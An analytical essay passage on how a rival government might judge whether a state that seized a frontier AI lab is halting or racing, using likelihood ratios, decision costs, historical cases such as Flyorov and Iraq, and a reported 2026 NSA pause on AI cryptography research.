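Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people habitually assume the worst, and that the situation doesn't force everyone to do so. State A therefore can't be sure how State B will interpret an ambiguous seizure, because that depends partly on which official assesses it, and State A should plan for a pessimistic one. State B's trust starts at 20%, below the lowest level in the experiment, which was 33%.

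Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from ministers, who have staff to check their reasoning and far more to lose. Yoder and Haynes think policymakers might be more rational than their players but don't assume it. The players also couldn't stay silent, since each had to make a visible choice in every round. If many people distrust a partner who has just taken a risk for them, they will probably distrust one who offers nothing even more.

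### Flyorov and the missing physics papers

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response. He then noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and that well-known physicists in the field had stopped publishing.

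Flyorov correctly concluded that the work had become secret because the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research that autumn, partly because of his letter and partly because of stolen British documents on the subject.

His inference worked because he had something to compare the silence with. Physicists had published dozens of papers on fission in 1939, and they would not all have lost interest in such a discovery so suddenly. Silence from a seized AI lab might be much harder to detect. Frontier labs already keep many of their methods secret, so there may be no steady flow of papers whose end State B would notice. It would do better to watch for other routines that stop, such as regular model releases, conference talks by particular researchers or job advertisements.

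Flyorov could infer from the journals that the Americans were hiding something, but not why. American physicists had begun to hold back papers voluntarily in 1940, mainly to keep their results from Germany, when their government was spending very little on uranium and had no real bomb project. If he had checked the journals late that year, he would have seen much the same gap and been wrong to infer a crash programme. Silence of this kind shows that people think the subject is important and dangerous, and a government thinks that about AI whether it wants to halt development or speed it up.

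Flyorov needed little evidence. The physicists stopped publishing to keep fission research from one rival, and their silence alerted another. If State A wants to hide the discovery that frightened it, it should avoid stopping all of one research team's publications on the same day.

### Iraq's undocumented destruction

Iraq shows what can happen when a government gives up its weapons and can't prove it. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared. No inspectors watched, and the Iraqis kept few records.

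The Iraqi government admitted in 1992 that it had destroyed weapons unilaterally, but until 1995 it denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. By then inspectors had good reason to doubt whatever it told them. They could compare what Iraq had bought or made with what it could show it had destroyed, and the figures didn't match.

In early 2003 Iraqi officials offered to test the soil where they said they had poured away anthrax. Hans Blix, the chief United Nations weapons inspector, warned that the results would be open to interpretation, and that weapons Iraq couldn't account for did not necessarily exist. The American and British governments took Iraq's failure to account for them as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and they invaded in March. The investigators who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared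 weapons years before, mostly in 1991.

The disclosure argument failed here because Iraq had disarmed but could not prove it. Saddam Hussein may not have wanted to prove it fully. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried about showing Iran how weak Iraq was. State A might similarly want State B to know that it has stopped training, while hoping that a third country believes its best models are about to go into service.

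American leaders were wrong about Iraq's weapons stockpiles, though they also had other reasons for war, and Iraq's government had lied so often that its silence was weaker evidence of innocence than most governments' silence would be. State B could make the same error with chips or model weights by assuming that State A is hiding every item it can't account for.

### The cryptography pause of late 2026

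A recent case in the United States is a small example of secret control with an unclear purpose. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, asked leading labs to pause research that used AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks that led to the request began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics. They hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

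The secret held for months. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's work had almost stopped in November, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). News of OpenAI's pause came out on 30 November. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and urged a faster switch to newer methods.

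Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and exact dates, and announced no pause. VandeHei could not establish whether every lab had complied with the request.

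If the anonymous sources are right, the American government had some research stopped and chose not to disclose it. That favours the calculation that assumes only 20% of halting governments would disclose the halt over the one that assumes 70% would. But this is a single case in one narrow field, and the labs kept training models throughout.

A rival also has reason to wonder whether the NSA wanted to stop the research or only to move it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a request to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it the first look at important findings. It would want those findings first whether it planned to repair weak encryption or to read other countries' messages.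 The security expert Christopher Soghoian, quoted in *美国国家安全局拟对AI密码学研究设限，谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic已暂停相关工作* (龙, 2026), said nobody ever knows whether the NSA's offensive or defensive side is giving the orders.

The warning of 2 December is better evidence than the pause, because an agency that hoped to exploit the weaknesses would not want its targets to upgrade their encryption. But news of OpenAI's pause had leaked two days earlier, which made it harder to stay silent. Suppose a rival starts at even odds that the NSA's main aim is protection. If 60% of protective agencies and 20% of exploitative ones would give an unprompted warning, the warning raises the chance of protection to 75%. If 90% of protective agencies and 60% of exploitative ones would give a warning after a leak, the chance rises only to 60%. The warning also does not protect messages that someone has already recorded and plans to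 decrypt later.

龙 relays one insider's complaint that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures hold for this kind of research, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead in it. A government trying to speed up development wouldn't willingly accept that loss unless the NSA had quietly continued the work.

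Even official disclosure can confuse a rival. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that on 2 December the NSA published a notice describing "a significant threat" to encryption, while in a joint statement with two other bodies it reported no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Officials in Beijing might suspect a cover-up, though the cause was probably poor coordination.

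Chinese coverage in the first days mostly repeated American and British reporting. 新京报's *美国国安局考虑限制AI辅助密码技术研究* (2026) carried a summary of the Reuters story by Xinhua, the state news agency, and 喻's *美国国家安全局被曝要求暂停AI密码学研究* (2026) combined that story with the labs' statement. Neither 喻 nor 龙 quoted a Chinese official. Beijing had worried so publicly about Mythos that somebody there was probably studying the affair. But a few days without comment could mean that officials were still gathering facts, didn't want to discuss China's own code-breaking, or had nothing to say.

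### A secret seizure and an open one

State A may announce a seizure without explaining it, or hide the seizure until somebody exposes it. The motive is unclear in both cases, but a hidden seizure also gives State B less time to respond.

Suppose State A seizes the lab when it is six months ahead of State B. If the seizure is open, State B knows the size of the lead on the first day and can start watching the campuses at once. If State B learns of the seizure four months late, the lead could be anywhere from two months, if State A stopped development completely, to ten, if it doubled its pace. State B can narrow that range by checking satellite photographs, electricity records and model releases from those four months. Until then, it may have to prepare for a ten-month lead.

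Secrecy is also evidence in itself, because it takes effort. Officials have to keep thousands of employees, suppliers and customers from noticing who is in charge. If 30% of halting governments and 60% of the others would try to hide a seizure, a hidden seizure halves the odds of a halt from 1:4 to 1:8, a probability of about 11%. State B should not lower the odds again because State A failed to publish proof, since a government that hides the seizure can't publish proof of what it did afterwards.

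How the secret comes out can also help show the government's motive. Researchers who lose their work to a halt have a grievance, and some will talk. In the cryptography case, 龙 reports that researchers were unhappy about the interruption, and people who knew of their complaints described them to reporters. If a halt is exposed, the leak may therefore include an insider's account of the motive. Staff on a project to speed up development still have work to do and perhaps a patriotic reason to keep quiet, so a leak from them may reveal less or come later.

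State A is in the worst position if it has lied. If it only kept quiet, it can still produce its records and ask State B to check them. But if its diplomats assured State B that the lab was operating normally while soldiers were running it, State B will want independent proof of everything they say from then on. An honest government that needs secrecy should refuse to comment rather than invent a cover story.

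If State A seizes the lab openly but gives no reason, State B can learn its purpose more easily than if the seizure were secret. State A may be silent because it has not decided what it wants or because its ministers disagree. Since State A admits that it controls the lab, State B can ask it questions and note which ones it answers.

### What private notice could add

State A could avoid part of the danger in public disclosure by telling only State B about a halt. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced two arrangements that might be used for this, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' official texts, which closely match, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and planned the next exchange "by November",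 while Beijing calls it AI and planned the exchange for November.

The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the November summit that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the governments to share good practice for testing models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents it covered or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

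It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the governments had announced no separate date for it. The leaders discussed AI at their meeting, and Trump said they had agreed that at least minimal limits on it would be good but had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported a more specific understanding, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither report describes a working session at which officials settled how to use the channel.

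A seizure might not qualify as an incident. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's models, which would cover a model that escaped its developers' control but perhaps not soldiers arriving at a data centre. The two governments could easily fix this by agreeing to report any takeover of a frontier lab, whatever the reason.

A private message saying "we have stopped" is nearly worthless on its own as evidence of motive, since a racing government can send the same words. A government that lies in private also avoids even the modest penalty for breaking a public promise, because voters never hear about the message. The message becomes useful if it contains something State B can check. State A might name the halls where it stopped training, the date it stopped, and a day that week when State B's engineers could read the meters. A racing government that made such claims would risk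 exposure within days.

The channel would also make silence more informative, because State A could no longer claim that it could explain itself only by going public. Suppose State B initially puts the chance of a halt at 20%, and that 60% of halting governments would send a message with checkable details, while 30% of the others would try to fake one. Receiving a message would raise the chance of a halt to 33% before State B had checked any details, and silence would lower it to 12.5%. Silence is uninformative if nobody is staffing the channel, so State B should test it during a calm period.

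State A can tell State B only so much in private if it is hiding the discovery from State B. American officials reportedly feared that China would steal the labs' work on encryption, so they had little reason to tell Beijing which mathematics to study. State A can avoid that problem by describing what it has stopped and leaving out what it found. State B would still learn that something had alarmed State A, much as Flyorov did in the library, but it would also know when and where the work stopped and have a meter it could check.

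## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to wait

Two months after the seizure, State B's analysts have several pieces of evidence about State A and disagree about what the evidence shows as a whole. They can multiply the likelihood ratios to get one estimate, then weigh it against the harm each mistake would cause.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the analysts start at odds of 1 to 9 for a halt, the low end of the defensible range for a seizure with no obvious trigger. To simplify the arithmetic, they count everything that isn't a halt as a race. This exaggerates the danger, because some governments that seize a lab without halting development only want to guard the weights or punish a company. All the ratios in this example are invented.

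| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a halt | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| State A suspends the release of its newest model | 1.1 | 1.1 to 9 | 11% |
| The campuses' power use falls from 2 to 1.4 gigawatts | 2 | 2.2 to 9 | 20% |
| State A publishes a cap on training runs | 1.3 | 2.86 to 9 | 24% |
| State A lets inspectors in | 6 | 17.16 to 9 | 66% |

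The first three ratios are low because a racing government could also suspend a release, move its training elsewhere or raise the cap later. Suppose State A also lets State B's experts inspect buildings of their choice at the three campuses, but only after a month's notice. If 48% of halting governments and 8% of the others would agree to that, the ratio is 6. The first three ratios multiply to less than 3.

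### When waiting is the better choice

Suppose that waiting costs State B 100 if State A is racing, and that starting a crash programme costs it 60 if State A has really halted. The right choice costs nothing in either case. If *r* is the chance of a race,

expected cost of waiting = 100 × *r*

expected cost of reacting = 60 × (1 − *r*)

Waiting is better only while *r* is below 60 ÷ (100 + 60), or 37.5%.

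Before the inspections, the chance of a race is 76%. State B's expected loss is 76 if it waits and only 14 if it reacts, so it should react. After the inspections, the chance of a race is 34%. The expected loss is then 34 if State B waits and 39 if it reacts, so it should wait instead, though the margin is small.

An attack needs a separate calculation, because attacking a government that had halted development would do far more damage than starting a needless crash programme. If that damage were 400, State B should attack only if the chance of a race were above 80%. It therefore shouldn't attack even before the inspections, when the chance of a race is high enough to justify a crash programme.

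The next table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the choice between waiting and a crash programme after the inspections.

| Change | Chance of a race | Wait only if it is below | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 37.5% | Wait |
| Starting odds of 1 to 12 | 41% | 37.5% | React |
| Starting odds of 1 to 4 | 19% | 37.5% | Wait |
| Inspections have a ratio of 5 | 39% | 37.5% | React |
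| Wrongly waiting costs 120 | 34% | 33% | React |
| Wrongly reacting costs 50 | 34% | 33% | React |

State B should react before the inspections and wait after them if the starting odds are anywhere between 1 to 9 and 1 to 2. The estimates of the harm each choice could do are a bigger worry, since nobody could defend a figure of 100 against someone who preferred 120. A minister who wanted a crash programme could justify one by raising the estimated harm from waiting by 15%. State B should therefore agree on these estimates before the inspectors report, while nobody knows which figure will favour which policy.

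### Errors that spoil the calculation

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. State A's suspension of its new model's release may have idled the chips set aside to serve customers, which would reduce power use whatever the motive. State B should therefore ask how likely the fall in power use is among governments that have already suspended a release, and might lower the ratio from 2 to 1.2. The chance of a halt would then be 53% even after the inspections, and State B should react. Analysts make the same mistake when they count an inspector's power readings and a spy's copy of those readings as two pieces of evidence.

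A government that wants to deceive will also plan its signals together. Suppose State A makes five small gestures, each of which 60% of halting governments and 40% of racing ones would make. If governments decided on each gesture separately, a halting government would be 7.6 times as likely as a racing one to make all five, a higher ratio than the one for inspections. Now suppose that one racing government in ten runs a campaign that includes all five. About 11% of racing governments would then make the full set, compared with 8% of halting ones, so the set would be slight evidence of a race. Honest governments plan their reassurances too. If one in five halting governments also planned all five gestures together, the ratio would be 2.4, still far below 7.6.

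The Allies used this kind of planning in 1944 to convince German intelligence that the main invasion of France would come near Calais. The Germans saw dummy landing craft, picked up radio traffic from an army group that didn't exist, and received matching reports from double agents in Britain. State B should therefore prefer evidence that State A's planners can't arrange, such as a foreign customer receiving the chips State A had ordered.

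The table of evidence also lists only things that happened. Suppose State A could have frozen its chip purchases by now, but deliveries continue. The earlier figures for a chip freeze give this a ratio of about 0.67, which lowers the chance of a halt from 66% to 56%, so here too State B should react. Analysts easily miss this kind of evidence because nobody reports that deliveries arrived as usual. To avoid missing it, they can write down in the first week what a halting government would probably do by certain dates, then enter a ratio for each item whether or not it happens. The ratio is 1 if State B had no means of seeing the item, or if the evidence is a silence that even an honest government would have had to keep.

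Evidence also becomes outdated. If State A has a 3% chance each month of turning aggressive, and State B learns nothing new, the 66% estimate falls below the 62.5% needed to justify waiting in about seven weeks. A change of leader can make the estimate obsolete overnight, though any chips State A sent abroad will still be there. State B should therefore record what it has learned about State A's motives separately from what it has learned about its equipment, so that it knows which entries to discard. It should also reconsider waiting if its own labs make a breakthrough, because State A might then end a genuine halt out of fear.

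### How real readers treat the evidence

Ministers may not accept the ratios that their analysts propose. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals widened the differences of opinion.

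Some of that divergence can be legitimate. If a dove starts at odds of 1 to 2 for a halt, a hawk starts at 1 to 9, and both give the inspections a ratio of 6, the dove moves from 33% to 75% and the hawk from 10% to 40%. The gap between them grows from 23 percentage points to 35, though both have followed the method. A hawk who gave the inspections a ratio of 1.5 would instead end at 14%. To find out whether the two are weighing the inspections differently, State B can ask each of them what share of racing governments would have let the inspectors in.

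Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union, and how the British government judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews. For each case, she checked whether assessments changed when the adversary's weapons or behaviour did, and whether officials cited those changes as their reasons. She didn't try to establish who had judged the adversary correctly.

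If costly actions persuade governments, the effect should have been clearest in Reagan's second term, when Gorbachev took one after another. *In the Eye of the Beholder* found only mixed support for that theory across its three cases, and no better support for the theory that governments judge intentions by counting weapons. The cases strongly supported Yarhi-Milo's own explanation, *selective attention*, which holds that different people notice different signals. Leaders attend to vivid information, especially their impressions from personal meetings, and those who are already hawkish tend to dismiss costly reassurance as a trick or the result of domestic pressures. Intelligence services concentrate on military inventories because they put most of their effort into tracking them. Yarhi-Milo contends in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

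State B's intelligence service will therefore probably report on chips and electrical power, while its president remembers how sincere State A's president seemed at dinner. That impression should get a likelihood ratio close to 1, because State A's president could seem sincere whether the government seized the lab to halt development or to speed it up. An honest State A could make better use of a summit by inviting State B's president to choose a data hall and walk through it with the inspectors.

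Deciding in a group may not correct these habits. Joshua Kertzer, who also worked on the Iran study, co-wrote *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), which reports a large group experiment. Groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived. In three earlier experiments, groups were as prone to hawkish biases as individuals, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. State B's analysts should at least write down their ratios separately before they meet. They should also avoid rushing. In research that included an experiment with time pressure, Kertzer and two colleagues found that people tend to favour retaliation when they think intuitively and diplomacy when they think carefully.

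Most of this evidence comes from ordinary citizens, but leaders may not be so different. Kertzer's review of 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public found that political scientists had overstated the gap between the two groups. An experiment with members of Israel's parliament also found that their readings of costly signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

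Two studies compared how Chinese and American respondents think about the *security dilemma*, in which each state arms to defend itself and frightens the other into doing the same. In a survey experiment published in 2024, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, but more among the Chinese. Taking the other country's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation, possibly because people who imagine how threatening they look to a rival then expect the rival to act on that fear.

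Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that theorists expect to calm such fears: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. Respondents in both studies were judging military and political rivalry in general, so the results are only a rough guide to how officials would interpret the seizure of a lab.

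Chinese and American officials may also make different mistakes. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, reviews psychological research for the US Army War College and finds that Americans tend to explain ambiguous behaviour by the actor's character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. An American analyst might therefore attribute a Chinese seizure to the nature of the Communist Party and overlook an accident at the lab the week before. But Abbe also finds that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, so an analyst in Beijing might consider whether an accident prompted an American seizure and still expect the worst. Abbe recommends seeking information that could overturn an assumption and using methods such as a premortem, in which planners imagine that their decision has failed and work out why.

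Power can also distort judgement. *The Damocles Delusion* finds that feeling powerful makes people see more threats, based on experiments in the United States and China and evidence on Russian and American elites. It raises the possibility that leaders of rising states are more afraid than leaders of declining ones. If that is right, State B may become more suspicious during a halt, as it catches up with State A.

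### Responses between trust and preventive action

Instead of doing nothing or starting a crash programme, State B could take limited precautions, such as fixing weaknesses in its critical software, guarding its own model weights, and lining up the chips and staff a crash programme would need. Suppose that with these precautions its loss is 40 if State A is racing and 10 if State A has halted.

| Response | Cost if State A is racing | Cost if State A has halted | Average cost before inspections | Average cost after inspections |
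|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 76 | 34 |
| Take limited precautions | 40 | 10 | 33 | 20 |
| Start a crash programme | 0 | 60 | 14 | 39 |

After the inspections, precautions are clearly better than waiting or a crash programme. With the losses assumed here, they remain the best choice whenever the chance of a race is between 14% and 56%. They also remain best after each of the changed assumptions and corrected errors that switched State B from waiting to reacting. State B can therefore tolerate considerable error in its estimates if it has a middle option ready. It should tell State A what the precautions are for, because State A may otherwise take the stockpile of chips as a sign that State B is racing.

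State B can also ask State A for one specific test, such as putting a power meter on the second campus by the 15th. State A can clearly accept or refuse that request, unlike a general call for more transparency. State B should say in advance which result would change its policy and how.

Asking State A to admit inspectors is more useful when the answer is more likely to change State B's decision. Suppose that before the inspections State B can only wait or start a crash programme. With starting odds of 1 to 9, there is about an 18% chance that State A will admit inspectors, and even then the choice is close. Knowing the answer before deciding lowers State B's average loss by only 0.9, compared with 7.3 at starting odds of 1 to 4. A sceptical State B should still ask, but it shouldn't postpone its precautions for a month while it waits for a reply.

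If State B wants to offer something in return, it can match the halt for a fixed term. If it stops its own training for two months, it loses two months of progress whatever State A is doing. If State A has halted, State A's lead stays at six months instead of falling to four, so State A has less reason to fear being overtaken. If State A is secretly continuing at its old pace, its lead grows to eight months, or to ten if it has doubled its pace. State B can limit how far it falls behind by renewing its pause only after State A has passed a named test.

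The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 shows why the fixed term matters. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing late that year, without inspections or an agreed end date. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had prepared during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy offered more narrowly not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, which others could check from a distance. Within two months the three governments had signed a treaty banning such tests. State B would need to keep its own researchers ready to resume and choose a condition it can observe.

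A matched pause may last longer if both states use it for safety research. In Gan's model, verified safety research on both sides extends the period in which they can sustain a pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable and a breakout less tempting. Both states racing is also a stable outcome in the model, so fear won't produce a pause unless one of them proposes it.

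### What should reverse the judgement, and when to look again

State B should decide in advance what would make it change its response. After the inspections, it puts the chance of a halt at 66% and is taking precautions. Given the costs above, it should start a crash programme if that chance falls below 44% and drop the precautions if it rises above 86%. The ratios here are again invented, and each row assumes that its observation is the only new one.

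| New observation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a halt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A turns inspectors away from a building they chose | 0.2 | 28% | Start a crash programme |
| The lab's training specialists reappear at an army research centre | 0.25 | 32% | Start a crash programme |
| State A buys fast links for chips that it says do only inference | 0.4 | 43% | Start a crash programme |
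| State A dismantles the links between its training chips | 3 | 85% | Keep the precautions |
| State A sends most of the country's AI chips into foreign custody | 8 | 94% | Drop the precautions |

The purchase of fast links barely crosses the line, so State B should ask State A about it before acting. State B would have less need to ask first if inspectors found that State A had kept a door locked after promising to open it.

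State B must also review its judgement when nothing dramatic happens, and its response window determines how often. If State A broke out the day after a review, State B would need time to notice and then to respond before the lead became decisive:

longest safe interval = response window − time to notice − time to respond

Suppose State B needs one month to notice a breakout and four to respond. If State A keeps adding chips during the halt, then under Gan's assumptions State B has a window of 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 5.2 after a year and a half. State B needs five of those months, so the longest safe interval between reviews shrinks from seven months to two, and then to about a week. Soon afterwards the window falls below five months, and no schedule of reviews is frequent enough. If State A freezes its total compute, the interval stays at seven months.

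If State B lines up chips and staff in advance and so cuts its response time from four months to two, it can wait four months between reviews after the first year instead of two. But if there is a 3% chance each month that State A's intentions change, a seven-month gap would be too long even at the start, because State B's estimate could cross a threshold for acting well before the next review. Reviewing every month or two would be safer, with an extra review whenever State A changes its leader, moves the lab to another ministry or stops a meter.

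If State B matches the halt, State A needs its own schedule for checking on State B, which could break out as well. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, compared with 12 months in the main example. If State A also needed a month to notice and two to respond, it would have to check on State B at least every six weeks.
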